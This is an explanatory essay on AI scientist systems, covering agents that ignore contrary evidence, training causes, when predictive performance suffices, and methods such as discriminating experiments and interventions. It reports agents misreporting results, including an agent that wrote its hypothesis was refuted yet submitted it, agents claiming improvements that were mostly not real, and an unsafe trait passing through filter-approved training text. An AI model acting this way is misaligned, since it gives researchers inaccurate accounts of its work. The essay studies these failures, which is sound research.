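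The 26% is also hard to interpret, because an agent whose first hypothesis passes its tests has nothing to revise. Unresolved contradictions are clearer evidence of bad reasoning. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated the ester's spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from only three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then blamed the difference on simulation error and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer.

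### Does the scaffold matter?

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix these problems. They first gave each model questions about every domain and used the answers to estimate its knowledge and its reasoning ability. In their method, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. They then used these abilities, the task and the scaffold to predict success in the main experiment. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the task and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

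These shares depend on how much each factor varied. The three models differed greatly in ability, but the two scaffolds were both simple loops that differed mainly in how the agent wrote its tool calls. The 1.5% therefore shows only that this difference mattered little, and Ríos-García and colleagues say they left out planners, debating agents and other elaborate designs. Other scaffold changes can matter, as when Hambardzumyan and colleagues clearly improved their agents' Kaggle results by changing how the scaffold scored candidates.

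*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) provides evidence that a scaffold can change how an agent handles beliefs. An agent that only had to plan its work never stated a belief and then updated it against the evidence. The agent did so when a protocol required it to give each hypothesis a probability and tie every change in probability to a specific result. The agent assigned these probabilities itself, so they could still be badly wrong.

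In another experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues started agents partway through an earlier successful run. One or two successful steps were enough to improve results on procedural tasks. On hypothesis-driven tasks, success rose only when the agent received nearly the whole run, which contained most of the solution.

### Evidence from newer models

Models have improved a great deal since these experiments, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. Zhang and Li tested Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, among other models, on edited gene data. When they removed the evidence for the right answer, the Claude agents reported in only 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. When the data supported a different answer, the agents followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

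Most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned that the dataset contradicted well-established biology, which might have been a reasonable ground for distrusting it. The stronger models did no better. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 answered correctly and responded properly to both edits in 35% and 31% of cases, compared with 56% for the older and weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. With so few models, the reversed order could be chance, and part of Haiku's lead came from changing its answer without saying that evidence was missing.

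OpenAI's *GeneBench-Pro* calls the same problem "a consistent gap between noticing and acting". On its 129 problems in genetics and biomedicine, the pass rate rose from 12.0% for GPT-5.5 to 28.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so models can get much better at the task while the gap remains. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), which scores how agents handle evidence from their logs, found that only 16–29% of the improvements agents claimed were real. In EurekaBench, experts who read the logs found that Claude Fable 5.1 had presented a fitted circuit as an explanation without ever testing that explanation.

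None of these studies used Ríos-García and colleagues' diagrams, so their percentages can't show whether agents now ignore evidence more or less often than in April 2026.

### Do the training data explain it?

Bisht and colleagues trace such failures to the way companies train language models. Kevin Jablonka and N. M. Anoop Krishnan worked on both this paper and the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, so the two aren't independent.

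Part of Bisht and colleagues' argument concerns the models' training data. Journals mostly publish successes, and scientists rarely record which procedures fail or which hypotheses they have dropped. The literature therefore contains many conclusions but few examples of someone giving up a wrong idea. More papers of the same kind, they argue, can't supply what is missing.

There is good evidence that leaving failed reactions out of training data harms predictions in chemistry. Bisht and colleagues describe an experiment in which Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues altered varied reaction data to contain mostly successes, as published data do. The correlation between predicted and actual yields fell from 0.78 to 0.49. Toniato and colleagues started with a model that predicted 52.9% of reactions correctly. Training it on 22 successful reactions raised this to 54.9%, while adding 748 artificial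 failures and using reinforcement learning raised it to 58.6%. With 220 successes, ordinary training on the successes alone did better than reinforcement learning with failures, so failures helped most when successes were scarce.

These experiments tested whether a model could predict a reaction, not whether an agent revises its hypotheses. None compared agents that had read about abandoned hypotheses with agents that hadn't. Language models are also trained on many accounts of failure from outside journals, since programmers constantly post broken code and explain what was wrong with it. If a shortage of recorded failures were the main cause, one would expect agents to reason much better about software than about chemistry. Yet Luo and colleagues found AI scientist systems selecting on test results in machine learning, where such records are plentiful.

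### Does preference training narrow hypotheses?

The other part of the argument is about preference training, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Earlier research found that this makes a model's answers less varied. Bisht and colleagues argue that it also pulls hypotheses towards what experts already find plausible, so the right mechanism may never be among them.

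The test for convergence used twelve models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. Each model read 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 biology papers, and proposed one new hypothesis per paper, ten separate times. Another program turned each hypothesis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two lists is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing.

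The researchers also used the Vendi score to estimate how many distinct ideas a set of hypotheses contained. Ten identical hypotheses count as one idea, and ten completely dissimilar ones as ten. Two hypotheses with a similarity of 0.64 count as about 1.6 ideas.

| | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, same model and paper | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity, different companies' models, same paper | 0.64 | 0.69 |
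| Similarity, different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Distinct ideas in ten hypotheses from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Distinct ideas in ten hypotheses from ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Distinct ideas in ten hypotheses about ten papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Asking ten models instead of one therefore adds less than one distinct idea on average. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that several AI scientist systems will check one another, but the experiment doesn't show that preference training caused it. All twelve models had already had preference training, so there was no untrained version for comparison. They were also trained on much of the same literature, which could be another cause.

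The prompt may account for some of the similarity. It required a single sentence based on "a gap or open question identified in the paper", and a paper identifies only a few of those. No scientists did the same task, so we don't know whether ten people would have given more varied answers. The similarity measure is also crude, since two hypotheses can use almost the same words but predict opposite effects.

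*Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* suggests that preference training causes a different failure. Its researchers gave agents four machine-learning ideas to investigate, and three of the projects failed. The agents sometimes described meaningless output, such as an error of exactly zero, as a successful test of the hypothesis. The researchers suggest that preference training rewards models for being agreeable rather than sceptical, but they did not test this. In the fourth project, the system's method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards also failed, but the system investigated why and wrote a paper about the cause.

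### What models already know

Zhang and Li came closer to isolating a cause. When they hid the gene names, their agents became far more likely to follow reversed evidence. Hiding the names also lowered the agents' accuracy without the data from 87% to 27%, close to chance, but barely changed their accuracy with the data, so the agents could do the analysis. The models and their training were the same in both conditions, so prior knowledge seems to have been overriding evidence the agents could interpret.

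Prior knowledge can justify keeping an explanation even when new data favour another. By Bayes' rule, the odds of one hypothesis over another after seeing the data are the prior odds multiplied by how much better the first predicts the data than the second. Someone who starts out thinking linear drag is 1,000 times more likely than the alternative, and then sees data favouring the alternative by 100 to 1, should still prefer linear drag by 10 to 1. A preference for the familiar answer becomes a problem in research on new mechanisms, where that answer is more often wrong and an agent may need unusually strong evidence to give it up.

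Task setup also matters. Zhang and Li's questions were multiple choice, so an agent had to choose an answer even when it had no evidence. They then added the option "the provided data are insufficient". With the evidence removed, the Claude agents chose the original answer less than half as often as they had without this option, and their accuracy on the intact data did not change. The extra option did not help when the evidence pointed to a different answer.

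## When performance is enough

Some agents in Eulig's detector study gave a wrong explanation for a measure that separated muons from electrons at 10 metres. A physicist whose sensors were all at that distance could still have used the measure. The three main arguments that optimising performance is no defect are that a theory's only purpose is prediction, that a test is enough when it resembles the intended use, and that some checks are complete.

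### Theories as instruments

Instrumentalism is the view that theories are tools for predicting observations and need not describe what lies behind them. The argument runs:

1. The purpose of a theory is to predict what people will observe.
2. Two theories that predict the same observations serve this purpose equally well.
3. So a theory that predicts correctly has no defect, even if the parts it describes don't exist.

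The economist Milton Friedman defended a version of this view in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), against critics who said that real businesses don't calculate how to maximise profit. Friedman pointed out that the leaves on a tree grow roughly as if each were seeking the most sunlight. Leaves can't seek anything, but the assumption correctly predicts that they will be denser on the sunnier side. Friedman judged assumptions by whether they are "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand".

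The philosopher Bas van Fraassen took a more careful position in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He accepts that theories describe unobservable things and may be true or false, so his view isn't strictly instrumentalism. But he holds that a scientist who accepts a theory need only believe that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things and events is true.

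Van Fraassen's standard is far higher than a good test score, because it covers all actual events, including the results of future experiments. The straight line fitted to the enzyme data would fail this standard as soon as someone measured the rate at a high concentration. The standard does not require a choice between theories that agree on everything observable, such as the power law and the fractional operator in DiscoverPhysics.

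AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is probably the instrumentalist's best example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. AlphaFold 2 compares the chain with related proteins from other species. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as proteins evolve, so correlated changes are evidence about the shape. The program does not simulate the steps by which the chain folds.

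In 2020 the organisers of CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, tested AlphaFold on proteins whose structures laboratories had determined but not yet published. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that its median error in backbone position was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms.

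A biologist who needs a protein's shape to plan an experiment can use a predicted one without knowing how the protein folds. The program also gives a confidence score for each part of the structure, but Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) found that even some predictions with very high scores disagreed with experimental data. They recommend treating predictions as hypotheses. Crystallographers already do this when they fit a predicted shape to their own X-ray measurements, which can expose a bad prediction.

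For this use, the instrumentalist is right. AlphaFold may not be a pure example of prediction without mechanism, though. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) found evidence that the network had learned an approximate energy function, a measure of how stable a given shape is. If so, part of AlphaFold's success comes from capturing some of the physics.

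### Tests that match the use

An engineer can defend performance without taking any position on what theories are for:

1. The error rate on a random sample of cases estimates the error rate on other cases of the same kind.
2. People will use the model only on cases of that kind.
3. They need only its output.
4. So a good enough test result justifies using it.

Suppose a model passes n random test cases without a failure, and nobody used those cases to choose the model. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of passing them all would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A thousand tests without a failure therefore put the failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, regardless of how the model works internally.

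One of AlphaEvolve's programs meets these conditions well. Google must constantly assign jobs to machines in its data centres, and a poor assignment can leave a machine with spare memory but no spare processor time. AlphaEvolve produced a short rule for scoring possible assignments, and engineers tested it in a simulator on records of past workloads. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and that measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator.

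Google's engineers didn't need a theory of computing demand to use the rule. If demand changes, they can see the savings shrink and run the search again. Besides a good score, they wanted something they could read and debug, which is partly why they preferred the rule to a neural network.

Medicine has long relied on the same reasoning. A clinical trial can establish that a drug helps without revealing why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 that it works by blocking prostaglandin production.

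### What Co-Scientist and Robin found

The best-known laboratory results from AI scientist systems are also about drugs. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) is the main report of Co-Scientist's results. Thakur (2026) explains in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* that researchers set the objective of finding existing compounds that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. They also chose which of the system's proposals to test, and tried those compounds on four lines of leukaemia cells and one line of non-cancerous cells. One compound, KIRA6, was most active against the KG-1a line and less active against two others.

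This confirmed an effect in cultured cells but did not establish why the lines responded differently, or even that KIRA6 acted through its intended target. Chemists designed KIRA6 to block IRE1α, a protein in the cell's stress response, but Mahameed and colleagues showed in 2019 that it also strongly blocks KIT, a protein important in some leukaemias.

In a separate study of liver fibrosis, or scarring, researchers tested 25 drugs on organoids, small clusters of human liver cells that reproduce some features of the organ. Co-Scientist had recommended three drugs that alter how cells regulate their genes, and two of them significantly reduced fibrosis. This result again shows an effect without establishing its mechanism, although the success of two drugs of the same type gives some support to the idea behind them.

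Robin worked on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang et al., 2026) credits Robin with all the hypotheses, experimental directions and data analyses in its main text. People did the laboratory work, and Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts reached the same conclusions from the raw data.

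Robin proposed making cells at the back of the eye better at taking up and breaking down debris, a process called phagocytosis. It then identified two drugs, ripasudil and KL001, that increased phagocytosis in cultured cells. The validation included retinal cells taken directly from human tissue (Ghareeb, 2026, *Robin*).

Robin did look for a mechanism. It suggested measuring gene activity in treated cells, and the results showed more activity in ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells. Thakur describes this as a clue, which seems right, because the drug might increase phagocytosis by raising ABCA1 activity, or it might do both separately. To find out, someone would have to disable ABCA1 and see whether the drug still increased phagocytosis.

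In one case, Co-Scientist proposed a correct mechanism. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had discovered that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by acquiring tails from different viruses, which let them enter new hosts. In 2025 the team reported that Co-Scientist had ranked this explanation first before they published it. Here too people had done the experiments, and the system had an earlier paper in which the team had already reported that the DNA used viral tails. Still, the result shows that these systems can propose a correct mechanism as well as an effective compound.

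The drug results don't yet justify treating patients, because they come from cells in a dish rather than from people. Nature Asia notes that the treatments would need preclinical tests and clinical trials. A successful trial would supply most of the missing evidence, even if nobody worked out what ABCA1 does. Knowing the mechanism would mainly help researchers decide whether a trial is worth the money and which patients to include.

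### Proofs that a computer has checked

A test set or a clinical trial only samples the cases that people care about. In mathematics a check can be complete:

1. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules.
2. The checker itself has no relevant bug.
3. The formal statement means what people take it to mean.
4. So the theorem is true, however anyone found the proof.

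*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) and Bisht and colleagues both point out that such checks are also far quicker than laboratory tests.

The computer-checked proofs of autumn 2026 support this argument. In September, 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians showed that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports. With a Lean proof, mathematicians can know that the theorem is true without trusting the agents or repeating their search.

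Humans still have to judge the premise about meaning. The official prize problem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses one. Many mathematicians also wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without such a force, and Lean could not have shown that the proof settled one question and not the other. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved, with a great deal of help from AI, that a fluid can blow up without an outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao described the result in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

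The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem, also from November, concerns the limits of quantum computers. It applies to any polynomial of degree d whose inputs are bits and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. If the value varies appreciably over random inputs, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it. The minimum influence depends on d and the amount of variation, but not on the number of bits.

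A quantum algorithm that reads its data T times answers "yes" with a probability given by a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the most influential of the rest, and so on until that probability varies little. A quantum computer therefore can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

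The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists who posed it, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had since gone through the proof and understood it. Lean had certified the proof, so their work wasn't needed to establish that the theorem is true, but other researchers can now learn from the argument as well as cite the result.

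### Claims that go beyond the tests

The usual objection to relying on performance is that people rarely confine a scientific claim to the conditions they tested. The philosopher Daniel Hausman made this point against Friedman in *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992), using the example of buying a used car. A road test shows only how the car ran that day, so a sensible buyer also looks under the hood. The buyer could ignore the engine if the test showed everything about how the car would run in future.

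Friedman conceded that a theory has to come with an account of where it works. The textbook formula for falling bodies, for example, ignores air resistance, so it works for a heavy ball but not for a feather. But it is hard to give such an account for untested conditions without knowing something about the mechanism.

AlphaFold also has difficulty with proteins that switch between two quite different shapes. Chakravarty and Porter (2022), in *AlphaFold2 fails to predict protein fold switching*, found that 94% of predictions for such proteins matched one known shape and missed the other. AlphaFold's good average performance on ordinary proteins had not revealed this weakness.

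Structure matters most when someone intends to change the system. In the 1960s many economists believed that a government could buy lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, because past data closely fitted a pattern of one falling as the other rose. Friedman argued in *The Role of Monetary Policy* (1968) that this would stop working once people came to expect the inflation, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together. Friedman saw the problem by asking why the relationship held, a kind of question that instrumentalism treats as optional.

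Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) ran a similar test on AlphaFold 3 and three other programs that predict how a protein binds a smaller molecule. They took a protein that binds ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, and replaced the amino acids that hold the ATP in place with ones that cannot. The programs still placed ATP in the same pocket. They have to put the molecule somewhere, which weakens the evidence, but the result suggests that they had partly memorised where ATP goes. Accuracy measured on natural proteins is therefore not a reliable guide for a drug designer who wants to know what a mutation will do.

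This objection doesn't rule out purely empirical validation. If the test cases had included thousands of altered binding sites, a good score would have been evidence about such sites. But people often need a prediction because nobody has made the change yet.

### Correct answers without understanding

Mathematicians have raised a different objection, which applies even when a check is complete. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's announcement, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, also called the Declaration on Math and AI. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving problems was "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that AI companies are pursuing the proxy. Geng and colleagues cite both Tao and the declaration to explain why EurekaBench scores insight as well as accuracy.

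Tao (2026) argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that mathematicians could once hardly solve a famous problem without inventing a method, which others then learned, simplified and taught. Solving problems therefore advanced the field's other goals, so mathematicians could use solved problems to measure progress on all of them. Goodhart's law applies to that measure too, and Tao thinks AI is particularly likely to trigger it. He lists five stages in the life of a useful proof: finding it, verifying it (the only stage Lean completes), explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory.

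In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which shows people why a statement is true. They point out that an intelligible argument can convey a grand idea without establishing the result. In their view, mathematicians have solved a problem only when they have both kinds of proof.

The complaint is convincing for Navier–Stokes because the answer alone has little practical use. In a post on 3 September 2026, Tao explained that engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their fluid simulations work, and that a proof either way would not radically change what they do. Most of the value was therefore in what mathematicians would learn from solving the problem. Tao feared that an AI solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

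Later work was more encouraging. Buckmaster and Alpöge's result without an outside force came ten weeks after OpenAI's proof. When OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, researchers posted simpler proofs within days (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026).

People can also explain some of the new arguments in ordinary terms. In a post on 8 September 2026, Tao describes a phone call in which Buckmaster outlined an earlier, AI-assisted proof of blowup. In that proof, large, slow motions in the fluid amplify small, fast ones, which take over at the right moment for the next round.

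These were famous problems, which experts were eager to read about. Tao's essay mentions dozens of AI-generated proofs on a website for problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a substantial number of these proofs were still waiting for an expert to volunteer to check them. Correct results are probably more likely to go unread when they are obscure.

In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that standards of understanding have always changed. No individual can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, for example, which runs to thousands of pages written by humans. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, so the disagreement is about how people will reach that understanding and whether AI companies are making it harder to reach.

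### Which tasks need the mechanism

In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) describe an experiment at ARIA, a British research funding agency, that gave their system, Albert, both kinds of task. In one, Albert used noisy measurements to make the best material it could from 40 simulated compounds. In the other, it had to work out the laws of five invented worlds, each with about five rules unlike those on Earth.

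Albert's theory of the alloy didn't have to be right, because only the finished material counted. The main danger was a lucky reading, which a repeat measurement could expose. In the invented worlds, the system had to produce the theory itself. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, but neither it nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three of the five in ecology, physics or genetics, even when Rowstron and Chadha counted only the best of three runs. The scoring didn't penalise wrong rules, so a system that found three rules and invented two would have got the same mark as one that found three and stopped.

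Empirical performance is enough to support a claim if testing covers everything that people will rely on, either completely or by sampling the conditions of use, and if someone would notice in time when those conditions changed. Otherwise, the claim needs a mechanism that is valid at the level of detail and over the range of conditions the claim covers.

| Claim | Is performance enough? |
|---|---|
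| This recipe makes a hard alloy | Yes, after repeat measurements |
| This rule saves computing power in our data centres | Yes, while someone keeps measuring the savings |
| This protein has roughly this shape | Usually, if an experiment will follow |
| This mutation will stop a drug from binding | Only if the tests included similar mutations |
| This drug helps patients | Yes, after a trial in similar patients |
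| This drug works by raising ABCA1 | No |
| This theorem is true | Yes, if the formal statement is the intended one |
| This is why the theorem is true | No |

How much testing is enough depends on how harmful a failure would be. By the 3/n formula, showing that something fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million tests without a failure. Engineers can run that many tests on a scheduling rule but not on a bridge, so they calculate the forces on the bridge instead.

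## Ways to make systems test mechanisms

A claim that depends on a mechanism needs more support than a good score on ordinary test data. Researchers have proposed several ways to make AI scientist systems test their explanations. Some change how a system picks experiments or filters candidates. Others change how developers train the underlying model, or what users must publish with a result.

### Experiments that separate rival models

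Several models often fit data from one regime equally well. To help distinguish between them, a system can look for an experiment for which they predict different results.

Suppose that an inhibitor halves the rate of the enzyme in the earlier example when substrate is scarce. It might block the binding site, which would raise the half-saturation concentration from 100 to 200. Or it might attach elsewhere and disable half of the enzyme, which would lower the maximum rate from 10 to 5. An experimenter can add the inhibitor at a substrate concentration of 5 or of 1,000:

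| Experiment | Predicted rate if it blocks the site | Predicted rate if it disables half the enzyme | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 5 | 0.244 | 0.238 | 0.006 |
| S = 1,000 | 8.33 | 4.55 | 3.79 |

If each measurement has an error of about 5%, it would take roughly 26 measurements at S = 5 to favour the right model by 20 to 1. One measurement at S = 1,000 would be more than enough. Whatever the true rate at S = 1,000, at least one of the two models must be wrong by at least 1.89, half the gap between their predictions.

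*LLM-ACES* automates this choice for systems of differential equations. Each round has five steps:

1. A language model sees the best and worst equations so far and proposes up to three sets of mathematical operations, such as one with sines and one with exponentials.
2. PySR, a program that searches for formulas that fit data, finds one system of equations within each set.
3. Ordinary code simulates these candidates from ten possible starting conditions. For each pair, it divides the squared distance between the two predicted trajectories by the squared size of the average trajectory. The median over the pairs is the disagreement score.
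4. The true system, which is also a simulation, runs from the starting condition with the highest score and returns 20 observations.
5. The code uses half of these for fitting and half for validation, then rescores every equation found so far.

LLM-ACES found the true form of the equations for 26 of 30 test systems, and a version that picked starting conditions at random found it for 23. The random version also lost six systems that it had already solved, and it had not recovered three of them by the last round. Each system had only one run, so a difference of three could be chance. The disagreement score is also fragile, because with three candidates, a single absurd one affects two of the three pairs and so determines the median.

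Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, switch between two ways of choosing experiments. While confidence in the leading hypothesis is low, their system looks for disagreement. Once the hypothesis stays stable when refitted to resampled data, the system picks experiments that will sharpen its parameters. They tested this on NewtonBench, a benchmark of altered physical laws:

| | Accurate predictions | Right formula |
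|---|---|---|
| PySR on fixed data | 74.5% | 24.1% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 68.5% | 24.5% |
| Bayesian experimental design | 63.9% | 11.1% |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 81.5% | 67.6% |

At least two thirds of PySR's accurate results came from the wrong formula. The two Bayesian methods also chose their own experiments, so being able to choose wasn't enough. LLM-AutoSciLab differs from them in several ways, but removing its disagreement step substantially worsened its results on all three of the team's benchmarks. Its lead was much smaller on simulated enzymes, where it found the right formula in 35.1% of tasks, compared with 31.6% for Bayesian experimental design. The simulators had no noise, failed experiments or laboratory costs.

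A more serious problem is that every candidate may be wrong. Suppose the inhibitor does some of each, lowering the maximum rate to 7 and raising the half-saturation concentration to 140. It still halves the rate at low concentrations, but the rate at S = 1,000 is 6.14, which contradicts both models. A system with only those two models would pick the second because its prediction is closer.

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) handles this by adding candidate models. The agent weights each candidate by how well it fits and how many parameters it needs, then chooses experiments for which the heavily weighted candidates predict different results. If even the best candidate fits badly, a language model proposes new ones. On simulated enzymes, the agent reached a given accuracy with fewer experiments than LLM-AutoSciLab.

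Murphy scored the agent on held-out experiments, not on whether it had found the true mechanism, because different mechanisms can predict similar results. One enzyme law that passed was the true law multiplied by three factors that didn't belong. In another task, the true rate was a power of the substrate concentration. The agent failed after fitting a formula in which the rate levels off, as it does for most textbook enzymes.

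CARTOGRAPH, the system in Shah and Kartik's *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026), responds to the same problem by declining to answer. It chooses experiments that address questions the data have left open, and after each one it compares the best model's remaining error with a threshold. Shah and Kartik tested it on three drug mechanisms that were missing from its library of models. Each time, it identified a wrong model in the first rounds and withdrew that answer as evidence accumulated. When the right model was in the library, it kept its answer. A measure of the best model's own uncertainty gave no warning in any of the three cases, because a wrong model can have low uncertainty.

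The threshold, which Shah and Kartik set at 0.25, matters a great deal. At 0.30, CARTOGRAPH would have accepted a wrong model for one of the three mechanisms, and at 0.35 for all three. They also applied the check to 40 successes reported by A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory that makes new materials. The check flagged all four that later analysis found inconclusive, along with four of the 36 that held up. The result is promising, but the sample is small, and they had calibrated the check on the confirmed successes.

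Shetty and Braga-Neto say their code can prove when no experiment of the available kind would help. According to them, LLM-ACES, the Model Discovery Agent and CARTOGRAPH all lack a way to do this.

### Constraints that come before the score

A search for the best-fitting formula will include candidates that no physicist would consider. *Engineering-Oriented Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes equations that fit the training data very precisely but break basic physical laws, which can make engineering simulations fail. A hard constraint that formulas obey these laws rejects such equations however well they fit.

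The simplest constraint is that units must be consistent, since an equation that adds a distance to a time can't be right. *DISCOVER* (2026) tracks units throughout the search and discards invalid expressions early, which also leaves fewer to try. King describes two programs with stricter checks. AI-Descartes tests whether a candidate equation follows from axioms that represent existing theory, contradicts them, or lies some measurable distance from a result that does follow. AI-Hilbert searches for polynomial laws that agree with both the axioms and the data. *ASPIRE* (2026) deals with agents that choose their own methods, and its scaffold checks every model the agent delivers against the physical requirements.

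Such filters are useful only if the search has also produced a better candidate. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) suggests that it often has. On 118 problems from current research, weaker models proposed laws as good as those the leading models proposed, but the laws they submitted were worse.

Some constraints exclude little, as the enzyme example shows. The straight line passes a units check because its slope can have whatever units are needed. Requiring the rate to level off would reject the line but accept v = 10(1 − e^(−S/100)), which is within 2.5% of the true rate up to S = 5 but 26% too high at S = 100. It would also reject the valid approximation v = 0.1S unless its author stated the range over which it holds.

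Some systems use a penalty instead of a gate. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a language model with a reward that falls when an equation breaks a rule, such as the requirement that turbulent stresses vanish at a wall. An equation that breaks a rule can still make up for the penalty by fitting the data very well. In *LLM-Guided Open Hypothesis Learning from Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy Experiments* (2026), a language model rates equations for physical plausibility from 0 to 10, and the top-rated equation determines what a real microscope does next. This check is even easier to satisfy than a penalty, because an equation could earn a high rating by looking like familiar physics.

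Constraints can also be wrong. Bisht and colleagues recall that in 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory of periodic crystals ruled out. A system with that theory as a hard constraint would have rejected his discovery of quasicrystals. *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) has experts check each constraint before a language model turns it into a program, and warns that applying constraints too rigidly at the start can restrict the search. Unit checks are safe as hard constraints, but a rule that summarises past observations would be better as a warning, so that a person can look at the exceptions.

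### Changing the parts

A more direct test is to change one part of the real system and see whether the explanation predicts the result. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this to other AI models, where such changes are very easy to make. Its agents propose a mechanism, run experiments from a library of 32 methods, check whether the result holds when they change the method, dataset or model, and revise the hypothesis if it doesn't.

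One investigation by Mechanist looked at how language models can confuse what a person believes with what is true. If a prompt says that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, a model may answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final really is, or "New Jersey", the true location, when asked what James thinks. Mechanist proposed that different attention heads, the components that move information between words, handle the two kinds of question. It tested this on Pythia-1B, a small open model, by setting the output of selected heads to zero.

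Switching off one head cut accuracy on questions about what a person believes from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on questions about the facts was still 71%, close to the 78% that Wang and colleagues give for the intact model. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%. Switching off random heads changed little, and the model's general ability to predict text barely declined, so the effects weren't just due to general damage to the network.

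Mechanist also ran the experiment in the other direction, strengthening the relevant heads for each kind of question. This improved accuracy by 15.3 points in a smaller Pythia model, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in a larger one, while hints in the prompt added at most 3.1 points. The gains from strengthening heads shrink as the models grow, so the method may do little for today's much larger models.

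These results are good evidence that the heads matter, but they don't establish what the heads compute. A head might only pass on information computed elsewhere in the network, and setting its output to zero may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. A system that tests enough components will also find some whose removal lowers a score by chance, which is why the comparison with random heads and the repeats in other models are important.

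Mechanist also found an effect without finding its mechanism. It trained a model to give unsafe laboratory advice, kept only the answers that a filter judged safe, and trained a second model on those. The second model gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of test questions, compared with 18.3% for a model trained on an ordinary model's answers. Only the source of the training answers differed, so it must have caused the increase, but the experiment didn't show how the trait passed through text that the filter had judged safe.

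A third investigation shows how an intervention can inflate a score. Mechanist strengthened an internal feature of Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences, to produce proteins with more helices, a common coiled shape. Predicted helix content rose from 43.8% to 56.6%, while strengthening a random feature had no such effect. Strengthening the original feature more raised the figure further, but far fewer of the sequences could encode a protein. Mechanist avoided this by also checking that the sequences were valid.

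Outside software, changing a part may take months or be impossible. Eulig's regime-shift check is an easier substitute because it needs no new laboratory work.

### Rewarding how the work was done

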